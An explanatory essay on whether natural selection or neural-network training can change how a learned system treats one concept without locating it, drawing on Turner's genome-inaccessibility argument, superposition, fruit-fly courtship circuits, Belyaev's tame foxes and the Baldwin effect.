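# Can selection or training make targeted edits inside a learned system without interpretability tools?

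## What counts as a targeted edit

A targeted edit changes how a learned system treats one chosen concept while leaving the rest of its behaviour nearly the same. Brains and artificial neural networks form most of their concepts, such as those of a spider or a promise, by learning. Natural selection shapes animal brains over generations, as breeders do with dogs, and training algorithms shape artificial networks. AI safety researchers want to know whether these outside processes can make targeted edits when nobody has looked inside the system to see where the concept is. Developers may want this ability so they can make an AI system care about something that can be specified only through the system's own concepts, such as another person's welfare.

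Fear of spiders is an example of a targeted edit. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, starts from an innate detector in or near the brainstem, which runs a fixed calculation on visual input and triggers a jolt of arousal when something skitters past. It responds to simple patterns of blobs and movement, so centipedes and harmless spiders set it off, while a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still may not. Yet people also tense up when they imagine a spider or are told there is one behind them. Nothing in view looks like a spider then, so the alarm must come through the learned concept. The edit in this example is that a system reacts with alarm to its own concept of a spider, whether it sees one, hears one mentioned or only imagines one.

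### Weights, activations and shared units

An artificial neural network consists of many units connected by weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Each input produces a new set of values in the units, called activations, but the weights change only during training. In a brain, synapses correspond roughly to weights, and the firing of neurons to activations. A representation is the pattern of activity that encodes a concept, and its neural address is where that pattern occurs.

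Designers do not choose these patterns. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Byrnes describes human learned knowledge similarly, as a vast number of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", some of which must somehow trigger innate reactions.

Superposition makes the entries harder to tell apart. A network can store more features than it has units, so features share units. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) calls this a central obstacle to locating a concept, because the concept is spread across overlapping sets of neurons and no neuron has a single, distinct role.

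When concepts share units, an edit aimed at one can change the others. In a toy network with two units and three concepts, each concept can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbours. In terms of the two activations, spider is (1, 0), ladder is (−0.5, 0.87) and teapot is (−0.5, −0.87). If an alarm sounds whenever the first unit's activation rises above zero, only spider sets it off, even though all three concepts use that unit. But erasing spider by forcing the first unit to zero also distorts ladder and teapot. Adding concepts can make the alarm less selective too. With five concepts spaced evenly around the same two units, spider's neighbours each push the first unit to 0.31 and also set off the alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would prevent this, but the alarm would then miss spider when it is only faintly active.

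Superposition does not by itself prevent targeted edits, but adding a connection can have very different side effects from altering the shared units.

### Changing the recipe and changing the weights

Training changes weights. Natural selection changes something further back. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, while the adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) turns the comparison into storage: about 750 megabytes for the genome, against about 4.6 petabytes to list every connection in one brain, or roughly six million times as much. (That estimate assumes 7,000 synapses per neuron, which comes to about 600 trillion. The lower count shrinks the gap without coming close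 to closing it.)

The genome is too small to hold a full list of the brain's connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that it instead carries general wiring rules that play out during development. Some of the results are innate circuits that supervise later learning, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likens to a teacher inside the same brain. The genome's size doesn't rule out a short rule that happens to single out one concept, but such a rule would have to work even though the concept's location in the brain isn't known when the genome is fixed.

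Selection works on whole systems. A genome builds a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and the genome is passed on according to how many offspring the animal leaves. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that death wipes out what each generation learned, apart from the fraction that humans hand down through culture. Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each round of selection. The rate of two a second is a deliberately low guess, but the comparison illustrates how coarse selection is.

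Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, keeps the system and adjusts its parts. It measures the error in the network's output, uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how each weight affects that error, and moves the weights in the direction that most reduces it. No step requires a description of what any weight does in the network. Gradient descent can also act on concepts that already exist, as when developers fine-tune a trained network on a smaller, chosen set of examples, whereas a genetic change has to be made before the brain has learned anything.

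Selection and training can each occur in both biology and machines. A developer who trains a thousand networks and keeps the best one is selecting whole systems, and a brain that learns from a fright is updating its own connections.

### Three jobs under one name

Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. An interpretability tool is any method that locates or describes what a network's internal parts represent or compute. In the spider case, though, when someone says that editing a concept requires interpretability, the word can cover three separate jobs: finding the representation, changing what it connects to, and checking that the change is the intended one.

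A trainer can teach a guide dog to stop at kerbs without knowing where in its brain the concept of a kerb sits. The training changes what that concept leads to, and the trainer then checks the result by walking the dog to new kerbs. This check is imperfect because the dog may have learned to stop at a slight change in her pace, which a walk with a different handler could reveal. Blind processes such as selection and gradient descent can also change what a concept leads to without locating it, but they lack a separate check like the trainer's. Their only check is the quantity that drives them, such as the number of offspring or the error on training examples, so changes that don't affect that quantity can go undetected.

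Finding a representation also does not guarantee a good edit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of ways to use knowledge of a network's internals, treats locating and intervening as separate stages and reports that the interventions are often not robust or predictable.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two jobs. The researchers fine-tuned language models on an overseer's corrections of agents' mistakes, making two versions of each model with the same data and settings. In one version, they trained only the band of layers that an earlier causal analysis had identified. On a model from the Qwen family, this targeted edit beat ordinary fine-tuning with all three random seeds and cut the measured burden by 84 to 86 per cent. It failed on models from other families. Knowing where to edit therefore helped in one family, but the researchers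 only report the outcomes and offer no rule for predicting which family will respond.

### Four tests

"Nearly as it was" can be interpreted in different ways. Four tests define a targeted edit more precisely: reach, side effects, repeatability and durability. Each is a matter of degree, and an edit can do well on one and badly on another.

An edit has reach if it attaches to the concept and not merely to a sensory cue. The brainstem detector alone lacks reach because it responds to a proxy signal, a crude, easily detected cue that usually occurs with the thing that matters. A spoken warning contains no blobs or skittering, so the detector misses it. A language model fine-tuned to give a warning whenever the word "spider" appears could fail in the same way. Developers could test this by describing an eight-legged animal that spins webs, or by using the word in another language, and checking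 whether the model still gives the warning.

Side effects are changes in behaviour that the edit was not meant to produce. A critic gave Byrnes a good example, in which someone is alone in a dark basement when a spider lands on an old exercise bike. If the brain ties alarm to whatever is active in the cortex at that moment, why doesn't the person become afraid of exercise bikes? Byrnes largely accepts that they do, but only slightly. He thinks the bike, the basement and the lighting all become weak evidence of danger, and a different bike in a bright gym then produces a reaction too faint to notice. He expects the reaction would become noticeable after five spiders on five bikes in five places over a few months. Byrnes says this fits his own experience, but it is a prediction from his theory and he offers no measurements. If he is right, learning from frights always has small side effects,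 and the edit stays fairly precise because spiders are present at every fright while the bikes vary.

In artificial networks, an edit's side effects can be measured. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* proposes scoring an edit to a stored fact on its success rate, locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same) and fluency (whether the output still reads normally). Such scores reflect only the behaviors they test. In the Qwen experiment, the model scored 0.84 on a set of general capability questions before the edit, and 0.84, 0.86 and 0.84 after it with the three seeds. This is some evidence that the edit preserved general capability, but the set had only 50 questions, so one answer moves the score by 0.02 and the test could miss a real loss of several percentage points.

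An edit is repeatable if the same recipe works in other individuals or other training runs. Every animal learns its own concept of a spider from its own experience, and a child born blind would build one from touch and conversation. The edit can therefore differ in every physical detail from one brain to the next, as long as the recipe produces the same change in behaviour. How often the recipe must work depends on the purpose. A gene can spread while failing in a fair number of its carriers, whereas an AI developer may need the edit to hold in every copy that people use. *Human Interventions as Labels* reports an aimed edit that was only partly repeatable. It held across random seeds on Qwen, but it caused what the paper calls unconditional collapse on gemma and Nemo, eroded behaviour that the training was supposed to retain on OLMo-3, and had an unstable outcome on Phi-4.

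An edit is durable if it lasts as the system goes on learning. An association can fade even if the concept stays intact. Byrnes expects that repeated encounters with harmless exercise bikes would erase the weak link to danger, or that some other system would override it, which psychologists call extinction. The concept itself might also drift, leaving the old connection attached to something else. Byrnes doubts that this happens much in adults, since they can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that the brain's pointers to its concepts stay basically stable after early childhood. This evidence is indirect and concerns human brains. Artificial networks have to be tested separately, by making the edit, continuing training on unrelated material and measuring again.

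### The isolated-effect test

In a 2022 online discussion, participants considered the claim that a genome cannot hard-wire a circuit to detect a learned concept, because it cannot specify where the concept will form. One participant partly agreed, but thought the better question was whether a genetic change can have an isolated effect on one way of thinking. If a gene's only effect, as far as anyone could tell without a brain scan, were to make its carriers think differently about seeking power, then the genome would have fine-grained control at the level of that concept, however indirectly DNA influenced thought.

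Another participant supplied notation for the test. Let *g* be a genome, *e* an environment and *f*(*g*, *e*) the resulting brain. A function *h* picks out one property of that brain, such as its attitude to power. One can then ask how hard it is to change *h* by changing *g*, compared with changing *e*. The test also requires the effect to be isolated. Let *h*₁ be the chosen property and *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on be the brain's other properties that might matter. A change from *g* to *g*′ has an isolated effect if *h*₁ changes and the others barely change across the environments in which carriers grow up. The list of other properties is open-ended, and the participant who proposed the test conceded that isolation would be the difficult part to verify.

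An edit can count as targeted even if it works indirectly. Suppose a gene improves the learning settings of a brain region that usually comes to handle mathematics. Its carriers may be better at mathematics although the gene contains nothing about numbers, and if nothing else about them changed, the effect would count as isolated. Usually something else would change, because a brain region seldom does only one thing. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, give a more general reason to expect side effects. They compare the genome to a network that encodes a compressed model of the organism, which would explain why most traits have a complex, distributed genetic basis. If so, a single mutation is unlikely to change one trait alone, though selection on many small genetic differences might do better.

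A defender of the original claim answered that the route matters a great deal, because the point of studying genomes was to find a mechanism that AI developers could borrow, and they can't copy an isolated effect whose mechanism is unknown. That is a fair objection to stopping at the test, but the test is still a good way to decide whether a targeted edit has occurred. It differs from the test of reach. For example, a gene that blunted the brainstem's spider detector might leave its carriers calm about spiders but as afraid as ever of snakes and heights. The effect would be isolated, even though the gene had acted only on a sensory cue.

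### Two forms of the question

A targeted edit changes how a system treats one learned concept and leaves its treatment of most others the same. Selection keeps or discards whole systems, so to make such an edit it would have to find a heritable change that has this effect in later brains. Gradient training would have to make the edit by adjusting a network's weights based on an error measured on its outputs.

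The answer may differ for selection and training because they face different obstacles. A genetic change has to work in brains that do not exist yet, each of which will form the concept afresh, so repeatability is hard to achieve. Once achieved, it makes the edit somewhat durable, since every generation rebuilds it. Gradient training can act on a concept that is already there and gives every weight its own correction, which makes reach easier to achieve. But it edits only one network, and the next round of training may undo the edit. A clear success in fine-tuning would therefore be little evidence of what genes can do, and gradient descent might still have plenty of access to learned concepts even if genes turned out to have none.

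## Whether a genome can refer to a learned concept

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that genes have almost no direct access to learned concepts. He starts with a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained system will probably have a concept of a tree, but before training, the developer doesn't know which parts of the network will encode it or how. The developer therefore can't write a program in advance that will read off how many trees the system believes there are. This is the problem of information inaccessibility, and Turner thinks it also applies to the genome and the brain it helps to build.

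### The argument from neural addresses

Turner's main example is the fear of death. People form their picture of the world mostly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and he thinks the cortex probably starts out with random connections that experience then shapes. If so, the cells that come to represent death depend on what each person learns. He adds that even the broad area that handles language varies between people. A gene can only lay down wiring by rules fixed before the person learned anything. A circuit that detects thoughts of death would need a connection to the right cells, and the genome doesn't specify which cells those will be. Turner infers that genes can't make people afraid of death by detecting the thought and triggering fear.

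Turner counts a circuit as detecting thoughts about death only if it fires when the person is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise. He applies the same reasoning to thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. Genes help shape the whole adult brain, including all its concepts, just as a developer's choice of data and algorithm shapes everything in a trained network. But Turner claims that this general influence doesn't provide a detector for any particular concept.

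The senses are an exception because, for example, the nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place, so a genetic rule can connect a circuit to them. Turner accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces this way and link it to reward. Byrnes's brainstem detector for skittering things would be another such circuit. Turner thinks the rest of what genes specify is fairly simple: the layout of the learning regions, the reward systems, and settings such as how fast each region learns.

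### Three possibilities and a changing estimate

Turner argues that at least one of three claims must be true: the genome overcame information inaccessibility in a way that AI developers could copy, it did so in a way they can't copy, or it can't directly address the vast majority of interesting human mental events. He believes the third.

The options are compatible, because a genome might have detectors for a few concepts and none for the rest. One critic said that evolution had found a method that wouldn't carry over to very advanced AI, but also expected only a few things to be hard-coded. Turner replied that this sounded like his own conclusion with some exceptions, so much of the disagreement is about how many exceptions there are.

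In July 2022 Turner gave a probability below 4 per cent that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. He didn't rule it out, because evolution had made many attempts and might have found a design he hadn't thought of. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised his estimate to about 8 per cent, but for the broader claim that the genome accesses several interesting mental events. He didn't publish the argument that persuaded him.

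In August 2022 he went down to 3 per cent, partly because of a dispute from the 1950s about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had treated a chick's pecking as innate. Daniel Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and objected that calling a behaviour innate explains nothing about how it develops. Because pecking is a movement and not a reaction to an abstract idea, its history in the egg is only modest evidence about whether genes can refer to concepts. The case does show that a behaviour can look prewired when nobody has studied its development.

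Turner made his largest change in October 2024, when he raised his estimate tenfold, to 30 per cent, because of gradient routing. In this machine learning method, masks control which parts of a network each training example can update. If the brain did something similar, a concept might form in a region that a genetic rule could locate. Turner said it wasn't clear that the genome can or does work this way, and his increase wasn't based on any new finding about brains.

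### How much of the cortex is left to learning

Some evidence supports the premise that most of what the cortex represents is learned from experience. In the 1960s, a team of researchers tested people from 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The team suggested that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings produces the effect. So experience can alter even basic perception, although this doesn't show that the cortex starts out random.

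Byrnes, whose account of the brain Turner drew on, says the randomness is only local. He explained this in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of Turner's position by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Byrnes thinks genes fix most or all of the cortex's large-scale wiring, which biases particular regions towards learning particular kinds of pattern. He compares this to an untrained artificial vision network, whose layers already connect in a set order although every weight is random.

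Byrnes allows that most people's concept of death may be in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but he doubts that it uses the same neurons in each person. Young children have no concept of death, and he suggests that some cultures might have two.

The precision of the address matters because a square millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. A connection to the right millimetre would also pick up other concepts that use those neurons, perhaps illness, funerals or sleep, so it wouldn't be a death detector by Turner's strict definition. But natural selection doesn't require that precision, since a vague alarm tied to death, disease and injury together might still keep people alive. Learning from scratch rules out an exact address, but a rough one might exist and sometimes be useful.

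Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed instead that people are born with a coarse model of the world that already contains a few concepts, such as other people, and that learning refines this model. Rewards could then depend on the coarse concepts from the start. The genome wouldn't have to locate the adult concept of a person, because that concept would have developed from one that genes had supplied. Kosoy based this on a mathematical theory of agents that she was still developing and offered no evidence from brains, but her proposal shows that Turner's conclusion depends on how much the learning system already contains at birth.

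### Relative positions and congenital blindness

A concept with no fixed place in the skull might still have a fixed place relative to other concepts. One reader of Turner's essay noted that simple sensations, such as something hot touching the elbow, register in predictable places. If the distances between concepts were also much the same in everyone, the places where these sensations register would determine the positions of all other concepts. The cortex is roughly a flat sheet, and on a flat sheet a point can be located by its distances from three known points that aren't in a line.

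Concepts that are close in meaning need not be close together in brain tissue. Death is close to sleep, illness and inheritance in different ways. Even four equally related concepts can't all be placed the same distance apart on a flat sheet, so any flat layout must distort some of the relations, and different brains could distort different ones.

Turner had considered a version of this idea. Perhaps edge detectors form in the first visual area of the cortex, shape detectors form at a reliable distance from them, and the concept of a person forms at a reliable distance from both. He rejected the idea because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. Their concept of a person should therefore be somewhere else, and a circuit wired to the usual place would miss it. Yet blind people care about others, so Turner concluded that such a circuit either isn't an important cause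 of their caring or, more likely, doesn't exist.

He called this decisive. The reader disagreed, arguing that neuroscientists don't know how the brain's physical layout corresponds to the algorithm it runs. A blind person's brain could look quite different on a scan while the concept of a person, and whatever checks for it, worked as usual.

Brain scans also cast doubt on Turner's factual premise. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) pooled 17 studies of 212 people who had been blind since early in life and compared them with 267 sighted people. Participants listened to voices, footsteps or stories about what people were thinking, or felt plastic casts of faces and hands. The blind participants consistently used parts of the network that is active when sighted people watch others act, though more on the left side of the brain. Bedny and colleagues,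 as summarised in *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, found that blind and sighted adults use the same regions to reason about other people's thoughts.

Blind people seem to use roughly the same brain regions as sighted people when they think about others. But about 70 per cent of the pooled activity peaks from blind participants came from five studies whose comparisons included silence, rest or some other baseline, so some of the activity may reflect hearing or touch in general. Scans also average over many thousands of neurons. These studies weaken Turner's counterexample, but they don't show that the concept of a person has a location precise enough for a gene to use.

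Areas that respond to faces raise a related problem, because their location may depend partly on visual experience. Sighted people process faces in dedicated patches of cortex, and Arioli and colleagues cite evidence that the networks for faces and voices may develop differently in people who have never seen. But if a face patch regularly forms in the same place because almost every sighted infant sees plenty of faces, a genetic wiring rule could use that location without having caused it. Miller makes the general point that a genome can leave out whatever information the environment reliably supplies.

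Turner's conclusion also doesn't follow for sighted people. Suppose a circuit that checks a location helps them care about others, while blind people come to care through voices, touch and conversation. The circuit would still matter in sighted people even though it fails in blind people. Because blindness from birth is rare, selection would do little to remove the circuit.

His argument also assumes that blind people come to care about others much as sighted people do. The available studies mostly measure how well people understand what others think, and neither of the two described here measures how much they care. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 116 children aged seven to ten about people with mistaken beliefs. Totally blind children scored lower than sighted children, and the size of the gap depended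 on their verbal ability. Arioli and colleagues report that blind adults understand other people's emotions and thoughts about as well as sighted adults. Perhaps blind children reach the same understanding more slowly, with language making up for some of what they can't see.

### Heritable values

Miller objects that Turner's reasoning would imply that evolution is impossible. Genes produce slightly different bodies, and the genes of those that survive and reproduce better spread. Hearts and spines evolved this way, without the genome having to scan a finished one. Miller sees no reason why the fear of death should be different.

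Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that the argument is about mechanism. He compared it to using chemistry to work out what happens inside a cell. The cell obviously works, and the chemistry only narrows down how. The comparison with the heart also leaves out what Turner's argument depends on. Embryonic development makes it predictable where the cells that form a heart will meet, but a circuit for fearing death would have to connect to a concept whose location depends on learning.

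Miller's main evidence is that human values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with genetic differences between them:

*h*² = *V*<sub>G</sub> / (*V*<sub>G</sub> + *V*<sub>E</sub>)

Here *V*<sub>G</sub> is the variation due to genes and *V*<sub>E</sub> is the remaining variation, assuming the two simply add. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 0.49. Personality traits have a heritability of about 0.4, and he counts them as partly values because extraverts find company more rewarding than introverts do.

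Such figures show that genes influence values, but they don't show how. A liking for basketball could be heritable because tall children get picked for teams and come to enjoy the game, even if no gene refers to basketball. Heritability also changes with the population. If *V*<sub>G</sub> is 49 and *V*<sub>E</sub> is 51, then *h*² is 0.49. If everyone's upbringing became more alike and *V*<sub>E</sub> fell to 21, *h*² would rise to 0.70 although no gene had changed. A trait can also be under close genetic control and have a heritability near zero, as the number of eyes does, because genes give nearly everyone two and most exceptions are due to injury.

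Miller also points out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He thinks this is hard to explain if genes set up only a few crude rewards at birth. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never meets such ideas in her sheltered childhood. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has had the chance to find the views that suit her. Byrnes adds that innate rewards themselves change as the body matures, for example at puberty.

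Turner and Pope don't claim that genes stop mattering soon after birth, so Miller's evidence against that view doesn't count against theirs. Pope guesses that genes explain roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and he says their theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Miller's figures therefore don't refute the theory, but heritability studies can hardly test it either.

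Miller also argues from the many ways animals avoid danger. Jumping spiders, for instance, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. Those eyes respond to something visible, so they fit Turner's exception for the senses. Turner answered the general argument with a hypothetical case in which frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but the undercurrent gives no sign that a simple prewired circuit could detect. Evolution might then be unable to make frogs fear it from birth. Biologists would keep finding dangers that frogs avoid by instinct and wouldn't notice that this one was missing. A long list of successful adaptations therefore can't show that selection can reach every concept that would be useful to reach.

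### What "directly specified" means

Kosoy asked Turner how he defined "directly specified", and argued that if human brains reliably end up with a certain algorithm, the genome has in effect specified it. Turner answered that the genome directly specifies the sunk-cost bias (sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it) only if it specifies circuitry that will eventually fire in sunk-cost situations and influence the decision. If genes set up a learning system and its rewards, and the brain then learns the bias, he calls that indirect, even if everyone learns it. He gives the example of edge detectors in the visual cortex, which he thinks people reliably learn. His definition makes the claim clear enough to argue about, but much narrower than the word "inaccessible" suggests.

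Kosoy replied that the phrase still has no definite meaning until someone says how the specification is decoded. The single letter T specifies a complete description of a tree if the reader has a codebook pairing the two. A growing brain and its surroundings decode a genome, and how much the genome specifies depends on how much of the decoding one credits to them. Ngo similarly complained that different people can regard the same method as roundabout or as direct specification.

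Kosoy suggested avoiding the phrase by comparing how hard it is to change a property of the brain through the genome and through the environment. This comparison is behind the notation in the isolated-effect test. She would measure the difficulty by the fraction of possible genomes or environments that give the desired result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one genetic variant in 1,000 makes people calm about death, and one kind of upbringing in 20 does the same. Finding a suitable variant then takes about 10 bits of selection, or ten halvings of the options, while finding a suitable upbringing takes about 4.3, so the trait would be easier to change through the environment. She also suggested comparing how much one learns about the property from knowing the genome with how much one learns from knowing the environment.

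The result depends on which genomes and environments the comparison includes. Among ordinary families, many traits will look mostly genetic. If the comparison includes children who grew up without language, the environment will count for much more. Heritability has the same weakness, and neither measure shows how a variant produces its effect. A variant might make people calm about death by rewiring a circuit, dulling pain or slowing learning in one brain region, and it would score the same in each case.

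### What the address argument leaves open

The argument is strongest against a circuit that genes connect to a concept by its location. When that location depends on learning, a fixed rule can at most pick out a region, which usually holds many concepts. Turner acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to a circuit that could find the concept in some other way. He thinks such alternatives are unlikely because they remind him of alignment proposals that sound workable but fail when tried. This is a judgement from experience rather than a deduction. Critics have proposed several alternatives, including crude cues that usually accompany the concept, matching against a few examples, and bodily signals that the learned concept comes to predict.

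A genome may be able to produce some fears without referring to what is feared. Byrnes doubts that people are genetically wired to fear death, and another participant in the discussion of Turner's essay thought that anyone who understands death will see that it is bad for everything else they value. A gene that strengthened the dislike of pain or helplessness could then make its carriers more afraid of death without containing anything that refers to death. It would probably also change how they felt about other situations that involve pain or helplessness, such as visiting the dentist or being locked in a room.

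## What selection over generations can wire by trial and error

A gene that makes its carriers more afraid of death spreads only if they leave more offspring. Selection changes only how common each genetic variant is, so it affects the brain indirectly, through development and learning. If two variants lead to equally many offspring, selection can't favour either, however differently their carriers think. It also can't favour a way of thinking that no member of the population has. A breeder uses a chosen test to decide which animals reproduce, such as whether a fox lets people touch it, but still changes the brain only through the genes.

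### How much one generation can supply

There is a ceiling on how much information selection can add to a population's genes in one generation. If a fraction *f* of the population breeds, selection supplies at most

*I* = −log₂(*f*) bits

Each bit halves the options, so keeping half the population supplies at most one bit, and keeping 1 in 1,024 supplies at most ten. Selection usually supplies less because luck also affects who breeds. If herons eat nine in ten tadpoles, selection can supply up to 3.3 bits, but it supplies none if the herons catch them at random. The limit applies to all the traits that affect survival combined, so in a generation where resistance to a disease decides who breeds, selection can add little information about other traits, such as fear of spiders.

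Even if the genome had room for a full list of one brain's connections, selection couldn't supply it. At one bit a generation, those 4.6 petabytes would take about 37 million billion generations. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes only about 36 bits, which selection could in principle supply in four generations by keeping 1 in 1,024 individuals each time. So the problem Turner described, rather than a shortage of bits, stops a genome from pointing to a learned concept. The address differs from brain to brain, so the gains from one generation don't carry over to the next.

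The ceiling also doesn't limit how large an effect each bit can have. A single variant can reverse an animal's behaviour by changing the strength of a connection between two large groups of cells.

### One pheromone with opposite effects

Fruit flies provide an example of a precise edit to innate wiring. Female *Drosophila melanogaster* carry a pheromone, 7,11-heptacosadiene, that encourages males of their own species to court them and discourages males of a sister species, *Drosophila simulans*. The two species separated two to three million years ago. Matings between them produce sterile or inviable offspring, so males of both species benefit from telling the females apart. Seeholzer, Seppo and colleagues (2018) traced the pheromone's signal through the nervous systems of both species to find where they differ, in *Evolution of a central neural circuit underlies Drosophila mate preferences*.

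A male tastes a female by tapping her with his foreleg. The taste neurons in the leg are much the same in males of both species, responding strongly to a *melanogaster* female and weakly to a *simulans* female. But activating these neurons with light made *melanogaster* males court more and *simulans* males court less, so the difference between the species had to be further along the pathway.

They found it at the input to a group of brain neurons called P1, which start courtship in both species. (*Simulans* males with artificially activated P1 neurons even chased a small rotating magnet.) The signal arrives by two routes. Neurons called vAB3 excite P1 directly, and they also excite a group called mAL, which inhibits P1. The net effect on P1 is roughly

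*P* = *av* − *bm*

where *v* and *m* are the activity of vAB3 and mAL, and *a* and *b* are the strengths of their connections to P1. Suppose the pheromone sets both *v* and *m* to 1. With invented strengths of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, P1 receives +0.4 and the male courts. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, it receives −0.2 and he doesn't.

The experiments fit this picture. When the researchers stimulated vAB3 directly, vAB3 and mAL responded equally in both species, but P1 responded only in *melanogaster*. They then cut the mAL fibres with a laser, which amounts to setting *b* to zero. P1 now responded in *simulans* too, although less strongly than in *melanogaster*. Seeholzer and colleagues don't rule out that other inputs contribute. *The Genetics of Male Pheromone Preference Difference* narrowed down the regions of the genome involved, but the genetic cause was still unclear at that point.

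Later work suggests that this part of the circuit changes often. *A modular circuit coordinates the diversification of courtship strategies* reports that P1 neurons also drive courtship in two other fly species but respond to different pheromones. *Strain variation identifies a neural substrate for behavioral evolution in Drosophila* finds that P1 responses differ even between strains of *melanogaster*, with no sign that the differences begin in the sense organs. A single species therefore contains variants that selection can act on.

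The fly edit is precise because it changes the connection between the detector and the courtship neurons while both keep their roles. Nobody can say whether the edit was isolated, because the two species separated millions of years ago and differ in many other ways.

This circuit also doesn't settle the case of learned concepts, because each of its parts has a fixed identity. The pheromone is a single molecule, and the same kind of taste neuron detects it in every male. The brain cells have genetic labels too. A stretch of regulatory DNA that switches genes on in the P1 neurons of *melanogaster* also marked the matching cells in *simulans* when the researchers inserted it there. A genome can adjust the connections of cells labeled in this way. As far as anyone knows, the neurons that come to represent death or a promise have no such label, and even a duckling has to learn through imprinting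 what its mother looks like.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Foxes learn much more than flies do, and the best-known attempt to change their attitude to one thing, people, began in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes near Novosibirsk with animals from fur farms, choosing parents only by how they reacted when a person tried to feed and touch them. The team kept the foxes' contact with people brief so that tameness would reflect genes rather than training.

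Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported in 1999 that the researchers had let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. The tamest foxes, which whimpered for attention and licked people's hands, made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. By the formula above, selection supplied at most about 4.3 bits a generation through the fathers and 2.3 through the mothers. Even added together, these come to about 230 bits over 35 generations, enough to store 29 characters of plain text.

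So little information could hardly describe what a person is, but it may not have needed to. Trut reported that ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks old, while pups from the tame line begin at nine weeks or later. The delay gives tame pups more time to get used to whoever is around, usually people on a fox farm. The foxes would then learn for themselves what a human is, and the genes would only have changed when fear begins. Such a change would probably also make the pups calmer about other things they met in those extra weeks. The tame foxes also had lower stress hormone levels, which again suggests a broad change in fearfulness.

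The experiment became famous for traits that nobody had selected. Trut described floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, which also occur in dogs and other domestic animals, and many biologists took this as evidence that tameness brings a set of bodily changes with it. The size of the effect varied widely between traits. She reported a white star on the head in about 12 per cent of the tame line and 0.7 per cent of ordinary farm foxes, but floppy ears in only 0.23 and 0.17 per cent.

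Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this interpretation in an article published online in 2019. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Old photographs from there show friendly and spotted foxes, so some of the unselected traits existed before Belyaev started. Trut and others replied that the Canadian foxes were not tame in the same way and that the traits did become more common under selection in Russia.

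An increase would not prove that tameness caused the traits. When only a few males father each generation, a variant for white patches can spread by chance or because it is near a tameness gene on the same chromosome. If Lord's group is right, the edit had fewer bodily side effects than it is reputed to have. But the later onset of fear suggests that its effects on the foxes' behaviour weren't very isolated.

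### How learning can guide selection

Learning may have filled in what the foxes' genes left out. It can also help selection find the right genes, even though what an animal learns isn't written into its genome. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, and Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated it with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

Each simulated organism has 20 possible connections, and it gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings meets that condition. Getting 19 connections right gives no more advantage than getting none right, so selection has no partial success to build on and would have to find the right setting by chance.

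Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection its own gene, with three variants. Variant 1 sets the connection correctly, 0 sets it wrongly, and ? installs a switch that the organism can flip during its life. An organism with no 0s can therefore reach the good setting by trying random combinations of its switches. Its children inherit the 1s and the ?s but not the switch positions it found.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, spell out the numbers. The population has 1,000 organisms, and at the start half of the gene variants are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Each organism gets up to 1,000 guesses. If it succeeds on guess *g*, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

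*w* = 1 + 19(1 − *g*/1000)

An organism born with all 20 connections right scores 20. One that succeeds on its 100th guess scores 18.1, one that succeeds on its 900th scores 2.9, and one that never succeeds scores 1. About three founders in every 1,000 carry no 0s. If one of them has ten switches, it faces 1,024 combinations and has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one. If it does, it has many more offspring than its neighbours, and its 1s spread.

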